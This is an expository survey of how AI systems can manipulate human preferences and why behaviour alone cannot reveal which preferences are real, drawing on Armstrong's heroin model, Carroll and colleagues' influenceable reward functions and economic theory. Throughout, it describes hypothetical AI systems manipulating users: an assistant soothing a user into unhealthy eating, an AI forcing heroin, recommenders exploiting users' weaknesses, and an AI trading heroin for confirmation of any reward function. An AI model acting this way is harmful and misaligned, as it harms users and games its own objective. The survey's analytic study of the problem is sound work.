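# Preference Manipulation by AI Systems and the Question of Which Human Policy Is the True One

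## Policies, preferences and the problem that manipulation creates

An AI system manipulates a person's preferences when it changes what they want in a way that bypasses their judgement. This matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, because such systems learn what people want largely from what people do and say, and they can change both. For example, an assistant that plans meals can please its user either by supplying what the user wants or by shifting those wants towards whatever is easy to supply. Ashton and Franklin (2022) conclude in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* that after enough interaction nobody can tell which of these has happened.

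*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some time afterwards, she tells it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food. The assistant can't both follow her original instructions and respect the autonomy of the Alice who is asking now.

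People already face this problem when they agree to hide a friend's cigarettes. But suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. The assistant soothes her, and Alice goes on eating badly, stops feeling guilty about it, and ends up satisfied. She would approve of what the assistant did, but the Alice who gave the original instruction might be horrified and call it manipulation. Even if Alice words her fast-food order exactly as she would have without the soothing, the order is now partly evidence about the assistant, not only about Alice.

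### Working definitions

A preference is a comparison. Alice prefers salad to a burger if she ranks the salad higher. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) note in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that psychologists reserve "desire" for an attitude to a single thing. They use "preference" much more broadly, for any mental process, conscious or not, that makes someone like or dislike something. The comparative sense is enough for most purposes here. Economists usually infer preferences from choices and call these revealed preferences, while a stated preference is one that a person reports when asked. Alice's original instruction is a stated preference, and it conflicts with her dinner, which is close to a revealed one.

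A reward function assigns numbers to outcomes or actions, with higher numbers for those a person considers better. People don't have such numbers stored in their heads, so Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function as whatever the best available learning technique would output if applied to that person now. Applying the technique again years later would probably give different numbers. They use the term "cognitive state" for everything in a person's mind that affects how they evaluate an outcome at a given time, including moods and beliefs.

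A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does in every situation it could meet, including those that never arise. A chess program's policy, for example, includes replies to openings nobody plays against it. The human policy is the same kind of rule for a person. Stuart Armstrong, who wrote much of the early work on this subject, defines it in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* as what determines a person's actions in all circumstances, and adds that someone who knew it perfectly would learn nothing more by watching that person. It is an idealisation, because we only see people in circumstances that actually occur. What Alice would be eating today if the assistant had never reassured her is a counterfactual question, one about a condition that did not hold, and the logs of her orders don't contain the answer.

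Influence is any effect, good or bad, that a system has on what a person believes, wants or does. Identifying an effect requires a baseline for comparison. Carroll and colleagues use a baseline policy in which the AI always does nothing, and compare the person with how they would have developed under that policy. If Alice would have drifted back to burgers anyway, in the same way and at the same pace, the assistant did not influence her in this sense.

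Manipulation is only one kind of influence, and philosophers disagree about its boundaries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* describes a common definition of it as influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion, but also reports doubts about whether all such influence is manipulation. Recent work on chatbots, such as *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), includes a hidden objective in the definition.

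### Two readings of the human policy

If the human policy covers every situation, it also covers those an AI creates. What happens to the policy when an AI manipulates someone?

One answer, the fixed-policy reading, is that Alice has the same policy all along, and one of its entries is to order the fast food after months of reassurance. The assistant's soothing only determines which entry applies. The other answer, the replacement reading, is that Alice used to have a policy under which she wanted to be refused fast food, and now has a different one because of what the assistant did. Her order belongs to the new policy and is poor evidence about the old one.

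Armstrong's post *Heroin model* gives a minimal version of the choice. An AI can either force heroin on a person or leave them alone. The person will desperately seek more heroin if the AI forces it on them, and will moderately avoid it otherwise. On the fixed-policy reading, the person has one conditional preference throughout, which is to strongly want heroin if someone has forced it on them and to mildly want to avoid it otherwise. On the replacement reading, the person has a mild aversion to heroin, which the injection overwrites. The scores below follow the post's scale, on which satisfying a strong preference counts 2 and a mild one 1, while frustrating them counts −2 and −1.

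| What the AI does | What the person then does | Score on the fixed-policy reading | Score on the replacement reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces heroin (manipulated) | Desperately seeks more | +2 | −1 |
| Leaves the person alone (not manipulated) | Moderately avoids heroin | +1 | +1 |

Both readings predict the second column exactly. An AI built on the fixed-policy reading would force heroin on the person, but one built on the replacement reading would not. Further observation can't help us choose between the readings, because the two rows already cover everything the person could do in this example.

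The AI in Armstrong's example starts out more than 90 per cent sure that the person would rather avoid heroin, so it leaves the person alone. Then it learns how people react in both conditions. Because it assumes that people always act on what they want, only the conditional want can explain both reactions, and it switches to forcing the drug. Learning to predict people better has therefore made its behaviour worse. Within its own model it isn't manipulating anybody because, as Armstrong's post points out, it treats the person's wants as a historical fact that it cannot alter.

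Under the fixed-policy reading, it does not matter where a want came from, so the AI steers towards whichever version of the person scores higher. This does not always favour manipulation. If the craving had been mild and the aversion strong, the same calculation would have led the AI to keep away. However, nobody has shown that a 2 for the craving and a 1 for the aversion belong on the same scale.

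The replacement reading looks obviously right for heroin, but not in every case. A commenter on the post swaps the forced heroin for the gift of a single sock, after which the person goes looking for another. The structure is the same, but the result is quite acceptable. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes a simpler case in which an agent presses one button until an outsider presses a control called X, and then presses a different one. X might be coercive brain surgery that overrides the agent, a release from annoying social obligations that lets the agent do what it wanted all along, or a change in which button gives the agent pleasure. The agent's behaviour is identical in all three versions. The possibility of release complicates any confident judgement about Alice, since her strict diet may itself have come from anxiety, and the soothing may have freed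 her from it.

Carroll and colleagues make a similar point with two mathematically identical cases. In one, an AI turns a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who then welcomes conspiracy content. In the other, an AI trainer nudges Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch, into a workout, and she is glad of the nudges afterwards. Many people will favor the preferences Bob had before the AI influenced him and the ones Diana had after, but the mathematics gives no reason to treat the two cases differently.

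Alex Turner tries to draw the boundary from within the replacement reading. In *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, a post about corrigibility (an AI's disposition to let people correct or stop it without steering their decision), he suggests that manipulation "overrides" the human policy while honest persuasion works through what the person wants. People who have been persuaded still buy shoes in the colour they like. If they all end up buying red whatever their goals, they have been manipulated. For Alice, the test is whether the soothing would have led her to fast food no matter what she cared about. The test is appealing, but applying it requires knowing what her goals were apart from her behaviour. One reply to the post objects that a designer who builds the override into the model has to define manipulation beforehand, which leaves an AI free to use whatever the definition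 omits. Another points out that people have memories, so ordinary remembering can look to an AI like a change of policy.

A good part of the trouble is that "policy" can take different inputs. If a policy maps a person's whole history to an action, it can never change, because even brain surgery is one more event in that history. If it maps only the present situation to an action, every new memory may change it, so even reading a book can count as replacing the policy. Neither definition separates manipulation from learning. The same problem arises with reward functions. Carroll and colleagues consider folding the person's cognitive state into a single, context-dependent reward function that never changes. They find that this either scores each moment by whatever the person wants at that moment, which is already a contestable choice, or leaves open whose evaluation counts.

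### Beliefs, circumstances and wants

A person's behaviour can change without a change in what they want. Alice may order the burger because the assistant told her that her test results were fine, which changes a belief. She may order it because the burger bar is the only place still open, or because the assistant put it at the top of the list, which changes her circumstances. Or she may have stopped caring much about her health. Only this last case is a change in her preferences in the strict sense. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a man who doesn't want the assistant to serve him breakfast because he has just eaten it, though his tastes haven't changed.

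In practice the three are hard to distinguish. Techniques for learning rewards work from people's responses, and each response reflects all three together. These techniques may infer that people prefer clickbait because they click on it, or that a weak chess player is trying to lose. This is why Carroll and colleagues speak of cognitive states, although they think that changes of belief and passing states like hunger should generally not count as changes of reward. The same difficulty arises with the assistant's soothing, which may have made Alice think the risk was smaller or mind the same risk less, and probably did some of each.

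Treating beliefs as a separate category does not make it safe to change them. An AI that scores well when its user is content can raise its score by deceiving the user. A designer could instead score outcomes by how the user would see them with correct beliefs, but that is a normative decision rather than a measurement. Steven Byrnes points out in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that true information also changes what people want, and that people tend to call an interaction "counsel" when it seems good to them and "manipulation" when it seems bad.

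There may not even be an untouched preference to recover. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often assemble preferences on the spot. In a classic experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its results as survival rates than when they heard the same results as death rates. People also express different preferences when asked to choose, rate or name a price, so even a neutral question to Alice about what she really wants would be a small intervention. Kanwal and Tran also describe preferences as layered, with momentary urges alongside goals, commitments and values. On that view, Alice may not have changed at all, and may have acted that evening on an urge she already had.

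### Where the question came from

Economists studied this problem long before recommender systems existed. Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in 1938, and Carroll and colleagues credit John Harsanyi with the first in-depth economic study, in 1953, of how to judge welfare when tastes vary. Much of the profession preferred to treat tastes as fixed, and George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that appeals to changing tastes had explained nothing of significance. Philosophers approached the problem through autonomy, asking when a want is really a person's own. Harry Frankfurt wrote about people who endorse or reject their own desires, and Jon Elster wrote in *Sour Grapes* (1983) about wants that adapt without anyone intending it.

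AI researchers encountered the question through value learning, in which machines try to infer people's goals because nobody can write them down in full. In an early post, *Optimisation in manipulating humans*, Armstrong observes that drugs, surgery or extreme propaganda can give people almost any values, and that we should expect an AI told to satisfy human preferences to change the humans if it can. Armstrong suggests defining the preferences counterfactually, but says it isn't clear how. Armstrong and Sören Mindermann then argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that behaviour doesn't determine a unique reward function even without manipulation. One of Stuart Russell's principles for beneficial machines is that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences, but a machine that influences people disturbs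 that source. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) still centres on which preference to align with when preferences change, and Byrnes considers the manipulability of human desires an unsolved problem.

### The candidate answers

Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have proposed or implied at least these rules for deciding which behaviour, or which version of the person, should count:

- Score each moment by what the person wants at that moment.
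- Hold to what the person wanted before the AI began to act.
- Use what the person would have come to want if the AI had done nothing.
- Let the person judge at the end, looking back over everything that happened.
- Learn from the answers the person would have given had the AI not influenced them.
- Fix the human's decision by counterfactual, as *Stop button* proposes for an AI's off switch, by considering both what follows if a human tries to press it and what follows if no human does.
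- Treat the human policy as uncertain, and reason over all the policies the person might have had.
- Ask what the person would want with full information and ample time to reflect.
- Count a preference if it satisfies the person's meta-preferences, that is, their preferences about which preferences to have and how they should change.
- Count a preference only if it has the right kind of history, whatever the person now thinks of it.
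- Act only where every version of the person that the AI could bring about would find the result at least as good as the AI doing nothing.

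## Why behaviour alone does not settle what a person wants

Developers have a good reason to train AI systems on what people do, because people are often bad at describing what they want. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, measured this in an online experiment with 267 American adults. Each participant chose between two lotteries 13 times, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would later choose lotteries on their behalf. Participants had some reason to write carefully, because their bonuses could depend on the agents' picks. Ellis and Huang gave the 13 choices to one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 and the written instructions to another. Both copies then predicted the participant's choices in 13 new but similar problems.

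The copy that saw the choices got 74 per cent of the new choices right, against 71 per cent for the copy that read the instructions and 65 per cent for a copy that knew nothing about the participant. The three-point gap is less than half a question out of 13, but it appeared in both easy and hard problems, and two past choices of the more informative kinds were enough to match the accuracy of the written instructions. The problem seems to be how participants wrote their instructions, because accuracy rose to 73 per cent when Claude wrote them from the same 13 choices. Where one agent did better than the other, 56 per cent of participants picked the better one, which is statistically no different from chance. The main results held when GPT-5.4 replaced Claude.

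Lotteries with small stakes are a narrow domain, and nobody was trying to influence the participants. More fundamentally, success was measured against the participants' own later choices. Three quarters of the participants showed at least one inconsistency of a kind economists have studied since Maurice Allais described it in 1953. For example, a person might take a sure sum over a gamble, then choose the gamble when both prizes become proportionally less likely. An agent can predict this switch without deciding whether it is a mistake or a real taste for certainty. If it is a mistake, an agent that predicted every choice correctly would repeat it on the person's behalf. Ellis and Huang note that where stated and revealed preferences diverge, the person's true preferences may be unclear.

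*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) describes an imaginary "smart" pantry that restocks itself according to what its owner eats. The owner can't resist Doritos and so has always bought small bags. The pantry detects that the Doritos run out and orders bigger bags, then more of them. Better data would only improve its predictions of what the owner eats. The paper also describes an audit of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, who found that the feed gave lower ranks to posts by friends of a different ethnicity or religion, although users said on reflection that they valued those posts equally. The feed had learned from quick, half-automatic clicks. Collecting more clicks would not settle whether the clicks or the considered answers show what the users want.

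### Rewards and planners

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, by Armstrong and Mindermann, states this difficulty as a theorem. They describe a person by two unknowns, a reward function R and a "planner" p. The planner takes in a reward function and produces a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person when p(R) = π, where π is the human policy.

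Armstrong and Mindermann assume the AI has perfect knowledge of a person's policy π, so it can predict what the person will do in every situation. Even then, it can conclude nothing about the person's reward function R. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can return the same policy whatever its input.

Suppose Alice orders salad on most evenings and a burger when she is tired. All four accounts in this table predict her orders perfectly.

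| Account of Alice | Reward function | Planner | What an AI serving that reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | 1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Takes the highest-scoring action | Help her do exactly what she does |
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Ignores the reward and produces her actual policy | Anything at all |
| Anti-rational | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Takes the lowest-scoring action | Stop her doing any of it |
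| Commonsense | High for healthy meals | Pursues health, but fails when she is tired | Help her through the tired evenings |

No observation of Alice counts against the first three accounts, silly as they look. Armstrong's post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares them to a theory in which invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. Since the two theories of gravity make the same predictions, their relative probability never changes, and an engineer can use either. The relative probability of rival accounts of Alice never changes either, but an AI will treat her very differently depending on which reward function it maximises. Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the AI does, some reward function compatible with her behaviour makes that choice at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

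A preference for simpler explanations lets physicists dismiss the angels, but it gives little reason to favour the commonsense account of Alice over the three silly pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner and the reward function together. Applying the planner to the reward gives π, so no compatible pair can be much shorter than π itself. The three silly pairs consist of π plus a few lines of code, so they are close to the minimum.

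Alice's behaviour stays the same if we reverse both parts of the commonsense pair, so that the reward function has her hating healthy meals and the planner pursues the opposite of whatever reward it is given. This makes the program only two minus signs longer, so an AI can't use simplicity to tell whether Alice wants to be healthy or wants the opposite.

The argument that the commonsense pair is longer than the silly ones is less rigorous. It rests on the claim that a sensible account of a person must record which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is, information their policy doesn't contain. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to state how much of each bid was error. These judgements vary across cultures,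 and people sometimes disagree with their own earlier answers. Armstrong and Mindermann present this argument as a conjecture. They also concede that their results assume a reasonable programming language, since anyone can invent one in which the right answer is a single character long. Even if the conjecture is false, the mirror-image result still stands and is a serious problem by itself.

Even if people were perfectly rational, their behaviour would not fully reveal what they believe and value. The post *Policy Alignment* describes an agent that ignores all evidence that love isn't real. The agent may think it very unlikely that love isn't real, or it may not care what happens if that is true, and either would lead to the same choices. The post proposes that the AI stop separating beliefs from values and do whatever the person would want it to do, judged by the person's own beliefs and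 values together. This works for a perfectly rational person, but for anyone else, according to the post, the AI must still decide which parts of their thinking are irrational.

### The heroin model, step by step

The scores in Armstrong's *Heroin model* come from a fuller calculation in which the AI's action depends on the choice of planner. The AI either forces the drug on someone (F) or leaves them alone (¬F). The person responds in one of five ways: strongly seeking heroin (a++), seeking it (a+), being indifferent (a0), avoiding it (a−) or strongly avoiding it (a−−). These responses have negligible value in themselves and only reveal what the person wants.

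Five simple utility functions correspond to the five responses. Someone with U(++) loves heroin, so forcing it on them scores 2 and leaving them alone scores −2. Someone with U(−) mildly dislikes it, so the scores are −1 and 1. The AI also considers compound utilities, which can differ according to whether it has forced the drug. U(++,−) represents the conditional want in the fixed-policy reading. Five possibilities for each condition make 25 combinations, but five of these, such as U(−,−), are the same as the simple utilities, so 20 are new.

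The AI also needs a planner, and Armstrong gives it the simplest one, which is that people act rationally on whatever utility they have.

At first the AI knows little about people, but its designers have given it a vague idea that heroin is bad. It assigns a probability of 0.45 to U(−−), 0.45 to U(−) and the last 0.1 to everything else. Even if everything else turned out as favourable to forcing as it could be, the expected scores would be:

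- Forcing heroin: 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15
- Leaving the person alone: 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.15

So the AI leaves the person alone. Then it learns that people actually respond with a++ after forced heroin and with a− otherwise. If people are rational, 24 of the 25 utilities are inconsistent with at least one of these responses, so all the probability moves to U(++,−). That utility favours forcing by 2 to 1, so the AI now forces the drug.

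A rule against altering people's preferences would not restrain the AI. According to its model, U(++,−) was true of the person all along, so it would not count its plan as an alteration.

The same AI could instead have a planner that matches the replacement reading, in which forced heroin makes people seek more of it, whatever they originally wanted. With this planner, the craving carries no information about their utility. Their mild avoidance when left alone still does, and it leaves five candidates, the simple U(−) and four compounds. Given the original probabilities, U(−) now has a probability of at least 82 per cent. Forcing heroin scores about −0.45 at best and leaving the person alone scores 1, so with the same data as before, the AI now leaves them alone.

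### The same utility minus 1,000

A commenter on *Heroin model* objected that Armstrong had not shown that the AI would force the drug. The commenter compared the compound utility "U1 if the AI administers heroin, otherwise U2" with "U1 minus 1,000 if the AI administers heroin, otherwise U2". The person never decides whether the AI administers heroin, so their behaviour cannot show which of the two they have. But an AI that learns the first may force the drug, while one that learns the second will not. The commenter concluded that the model leaves the AI's behaviour undefined.

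The objection has solid mathematics behind it. In inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers rewards from behaviour, even someone who is almost rational reveals their reward function only up to a quantity attached to each state of the world, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the formula:

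r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + β·E[h(s′)] − h(s)

Here s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state and β the discount on the future, while h can be any function of the state. The change lowers the value of being in state s by h(s) but does not change the ranking of actions within that state. Subtracting a constant from everything that follows a forced injection is a special case, provided the person can't move between the two branches. The AI chooses between the branches, but the person only ever compares actions within a branch, so their behaviour gives no evidence about which branch they prefer.

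Armstrong replied that comparing utility functions always requires some normalisation, a rule for putting them on a common scale, and that such a rule might also cover the two branches. His original setup used reward signals, and the AI judged the size of a reward by how hard the person worked for it, so desperate seeking counted as evidence of high utility. The commenter asked why it shouldn't count as evidence of very low utility when the heroin runs out. An addict's urgency is consistent with both readings, and Armstrong called the objection a good point.

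The commenter proposed checking whether the person tries to cause or prevent the event. If they do neither, the AI should treat the branches as equally good. This is sensible for an injection that the person can see coming, but much weaker for Alice, who doesn't resist her assistant's reassurance because she doesn't notice that it is changing her. The AI would then count well-hidden manipulation as neutral.

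They also disagreed about whether "making preferences easier to satisfy" was a fair description, since addicts may demand more heroin than the AI can supply. Armstrong answered that heroin was only the first step. Once the person is addicted, the AI can ask whether their true reward function is r and offer heroin in exchange for a yes. If it assumes that people are rational, it can get confirmation of any r.

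The objection supports the earlier doubt about whether the 2 and the 1 belong on one scale, but it doesn't make the AI any safer. If behaviour doesn't determine the constant, then whether the AI forces heroin on someone depends on what its designers assumed about that constant, perhaps unknowingly.

### Assumptions that would break the tie

An AI needs normative assumptions to choose between compatible pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann use this term for claims about what counts as a reasonable reward or a reasonable error, which the AI can't derive from observation. One such assumption is that forcing heroin on a person overrides their own preferences. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives more everyday examples, such as that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry and that this is bad, that moral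 values matter more than tastes, and that an idealised version of a person's preferences should leave out their unconscious prejudices. Economists have their own assumptions about which choices to discard as suspect, and some AI researchers propose counting only the answers a person would have given without the AI's influence.

A common technical assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better options more often than worse ones. This allows for random mistakes but counts a repeated mistake as a preference. A commenter on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* suggests assuming instead that people learn. If a toddler is offered a cricket and a cupcake at each meal and eats either one at first, but reliably chooses the cupcake by the fiftieth meal, the toddler has presumably learned which is better.

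*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) works out how much an observer can gain from that idea, which depends on how the person learns. If the observer assumes only that the person's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks towards zero, it can identify the best action but isn't guaranteed to learn how much better that action is than the others. If it assumes a specific formula for the noise, and that the person's estimates converge on the truth at a certain rate, it can also learn how much better the action is, once it fixes the scale. Both cases assume that the true reward stays the same while the person learns about it. This assumption may be wrong for someone under an AI's influence. An observer who relied on it would treat Alice's settled habit of ordering burgers as a discovery about her tastes, and as better evidence than anything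 she did in the first week.

Data can't supply the missing assumption because all the data are consequences of π, and every compatible pair already predicts π. Asking Alice whether the burger was a mistake doesn't solve this, because her answer is one more action, and the AI needs a planner to judge whether such answers are honest and well informed. Predictive accuracy doesn't show that the assumptions are right either. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* warns that if an analyst makes the wrong assumptions, the estimated rewards will be wrong even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly. It also reports that certain predictions about unobserved conditions remain valid even when the rewards are not fully determined.

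In Gorman and Armstrong's simulation of a video recommender, five numbers describe what each simulated user enjoys, and five more describe how susceptible they are to tricks such as cliff-hangers. The probability that a user watches a video to the end is exp(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²), where Δ_R is the distance between the video and the user's tastes, and Δ_p is the distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses. Both distances affect the probability in the same way, so a recommender could learn all ten numbers from viewing records without identifying which five describe the user's tastes.

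Those labels make a large difference to the users. A recommender that is given all ten numbers and maximises viewing gets users to finish 77 per cent of its videos, and leaves them at about −2.4 on a scale where 0 is doing something else. One that chooses the video closest to their tastes gets them to finish 46 per cent and leaves them at about +3. Gorman and Armstrong chose the scale, so the sizes mean little, but the change of sign comes entirely from a distinction that the viewing records don't contain.

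People judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions, and hope that a small set of these would let a machine work out the rest from data. Evidence from inside the person's head might also help. In an appendix, they describe a poker player with a strong hand who calls a confident opponent's bet. She may want the money and calculate the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter the man by losing to him and judge his hand from his manner. She calls in both cases, so the call doesn't show which explanation is right. If she were a computer program, the code would show whether she had used the cards or his manner, as long as the variable labelled as a card estimate really was one, but nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain.

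## How economists treat preferences that depend on circumstances

Economists also need assumptions that they can't infer from behaviour, and they have usually assumed that tastes stay the same. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, defended a bold version of this assumption, in which tastes are like the Rocky Mountains: they will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. On this view, when behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes, even a well-hidden one. Stigler and Becker did not claim to prove this, but recommended it because they expected it to explain more than the alternative, in which economists stop looking for explanations once they reach a difference in tastes.

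### Changed tastes or more skill

Stigler and Becker's first example is music. People who hear a lot of good music tend to want more of it, which Alfred Marshall attributed to a growing taste. Stigler and Becker instead treat the listener as producing "music appreciation" from listening time and skill. Past listening adds to her skill, which they call consumption capital, so each hour now yields more appreciation. This leads her to consume more appreciation even though her tastes haven't changed.

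Suppose Alice has ten free hours a week and spends one of them on jazz. Some months later she spends four. If h is her hours of jazz, we can score her week as

2w√h + (10 − h)

where w is how much she cares about jazz. Her best choice of h is w², so if w rises from 1 to 2, her listening rises from one hour to four. On this account, her tastes changed. Now hold her tastes fixed and give her a skill level S, so that h hours yield S·h units of appreciation:

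2√(S·h) + (10 − h)

Her best choice is now h = S, and if her skill rises from 1 to 4, her listening again rises from one hour to four. The two formulas are identical whenever w = √S, so the accounts agree about every way she could divide her time. (Stigler and Becker's listener also looks ahead and treats early listening as an investment, which this example leaves out.)

They disagree about whether she is better off:

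| Account | Score of the one-hour week | Score of the four-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Skill grew, tastes fixed | 11 (with her old skill) | 14 (with her new skill) |
| Tastes changed, judged by the old tastes | 11 | 10 |
| Tastes changed, judged by the new tastes | 13 | 14 |

She has gained 3 points if her skill grew, but if her tastes changed, she has lost 1 point judged by her old tastes and gained 1 judged by her new ones.

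Stigler and Becker treat heroin the same way, except that each dose depletes the user's capacity for euphoria, so the same euphoria takes more heroin next time. If the user is unwilling to give up much euphoria as it takes more heroin to produce, heroin use grows while euphoria falls. In Armstrong's heroin model, the AI takes desperate seeking as evidence of high utility. Stigler and Becker hold tastes fixed, as that AI does, yet the people they describe seek more heroin while getting less euphoria from it. They conclude that users who accurately foresee the consequences are better off than if someone had stopped them. But that argument relies on the users having chosen to start, so it doesn't support an AI forcing the drug on someone.

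*Accounting for Tastes* (Becker, 1996) added a second stock of capital for social influences and applied the approach to advertising and peer pressure. It seems that any influence could be made to fit. We could say that the assistant's reassurance reduced the guilt Alice feels about eating a burger but did not change her tastes. That description would match everything she does, and it would make the reassurance a benefit to her.

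### When a policy changes the standard used to judge it

Other economists allow tastes to change. Carl Christian von Weizsäcker's *Notes on Endogenous Change of Tastes* (1971) models consumers whose tastes in each period depend on what they consumed in the previous one. He asked whether economists can treat the demand these consumers settle into as the product of stable long-run preferences.

Suppose that Alice's w² each week equals 1 plus three quarters of the hours she listened the week before. If she starts from zero hours, she listens for 1 hour in the first week, 1.75 in the second and about 2.3 in the third, gradually approaching 4. Every week she does what is best by that week's tastes, but by her original tastes the week she ends up with is worth 10, compared with 11 for her first week. A recommender that only followed its user's latest wishes could lead her down this path.

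In *Endogenous Preferences* (1998), Samuel Bowles extended the point from consumption to institutions, arguing that markets and other economic institutions shape people's values and tastes as well as allocate goods. Economists call a preference endogenous when the circumstances or institutions being evaluated helped to produce it.

Endogenous preferences are a problem for welfare economics because the field judges policies by the preferences of the people affected. Suppose a city is deciding whether to fund concerts that would turn Alice's one-hour week into a four-hour week. She would oppose the change if surveyed beforehand and favour it if surveyed afterwards. Because she would prefer whichever outcome she had, a planner who consults current preferences will approve of whatever is already in place. In other cases, each policy could leave people wishing for the alternative. Philosophers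 worry about a related case, adaptive preferences, in which people come to want only what they can get.

The skill account avoids all this by using one scale throughout, but Alice's choices give no reason to believe it over the other.

### Counting only the choices that never reverse

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, stop looking for the preferences behind choices and use the choices themselves as guidance. They describe a choice situation as a pair (X, d). X is the set of available options, and d is an "ancillary condition", a feature of the setting that may affect what someone picks but that the evaluator treats as irrelevant to how good the options are. Examples are the order of a menu, the default option and the time of the decision. Their rule is:

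x P* y if and only if the person never chooses y in any choice situation that counts and in which x is also available.

The evaluator has to decide which details of a choice belong in d, the ancillary conditions, and which belong in the description of the options. If every detail went into the options, no option would ever appear in two situations, and past choices would give no guidance. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if somebody else made the decision. If a planner must give someone a red or a green car, the colour stays the same whoever decides, so it is part of the option, and the planner can ask which car the person would choose. The circumstances in which the person would choose are ancillary because they change when the planner decides instead. Hunger belongs with the options because it affects the experience of eating as well as the choice.

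Suppose Alice orders dinner in a calm condition, where she has all afternoon to decide, and in a pressured one, where her assistant shows a countdown clock and the words "last chance".

| Available options | Calm choice | Pressured choice |
|---|---|---|
| Salad, burger | Salad | Burger |
| Salad, fried chicken | Salad | Salad |
| Burger, fried chicken | Burger | Burger |
| All three | Salad | Burger |

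She never chooses the chicken when either of the others is available, so both rank above it. She chooses the salad over the burger once and the burger over the salad once, so the rule leaves them unranked. Excluding either condition gives a full ranking, which is salad, burger, chicken without the pressured condition and burger, salad, chicken without the calm one. The table gives no basis for deciding which condition to exclude.

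Bernheim and Rangel exclude a choice mainly when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. The person may have noticed only some of them, had a lapse of memory, or wrongly predicted the consequences. If Alice wrongly believed that the salad would be gone when the clock ran out, she misunderstood her options, and a simple test of what she knew could show this. If she understood everything and just wanted the burger more when hurried, there is no reason to exclude either choice on this ground.

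They mention removing situations that "confuse or manipulate the decision maker", but the test they develop checks for confusion, so manipulation that leaves a person's beliefs accurate would pass it. If the soothing made Alice mind a health risk less without changing her estimate of the risk, her order still counts.

Their work on addiction gives an idea of the evidence they have in mind. Citing neuroscience, they argue that repeated drug use causes the brain's system for forecasting rewards to malfunction around cues associated with the drug. They therefore discount choices made near those cues and rely on others, such as advance commitments. In Armstrong's example, this would discard the desperate seeking and keep the mild avoidance, as the replacement reading does. But they justify discounting choices with evidence of a faulty forecast, and a comparable fault would be much harder to find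 in someone who has simply been reassured.

The rule never ranks options in a circle, provided that the situations that count include every finite menu. If it ranked salad above burger, burger above chicken and chicken above salad, Alice could not choose anything from a menu of all three, but she always chooses something. The rule also never overrules a choice that counts, and Bernheim and Rangel prove that every other criterion with this property ranks fewer pairs.

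This deference makes the rule easy to exploit, because a single contrary choice removes a ranking. If an AI gets Alice to take the burger once, in a situation nobody has excluded, the rule no longer ranks salad above burgers. An AI instructed only to avoid unambiguous harm may then serve her burgers.

So our conclusion about what Alice prefers depends almost entirely on which situations we exclude. Going with the choice she makes in most conditions doesn't work well, because the result depends on how we count conditions, and anyone can change the count by adding variants of one condition. People may also choose best in a rare condition. Asking Alice which of her choices should count doesn't work well either, because her answer is another choice, and it can't settle the conflict unless we have already decided that it outranks the others.

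Calm is not obviously the right standard either. Franklin and colleagues point out that wanting decisions to be free of pressure is itself a meta-preference, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge in the more emotional parts of their lives. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge a similar dispute about timing, in which some people hold that we appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of us.

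### The inner rational agent

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to the whole project of recovering preferences by correcting choices. "Preference purification", a term they take from the philosopher Daniel Hausman, means treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructing what the person would have preferred with better reasoning. In their view, this assumes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychologists have explained much about the shell, but nobody has explained how the agent inside would form consistent preferences.

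One example is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had already received the mug and could sell it back wanted a median of $7.12. The gap seems irrational, but we can't tell from it whether the first price is too low or the second too high.

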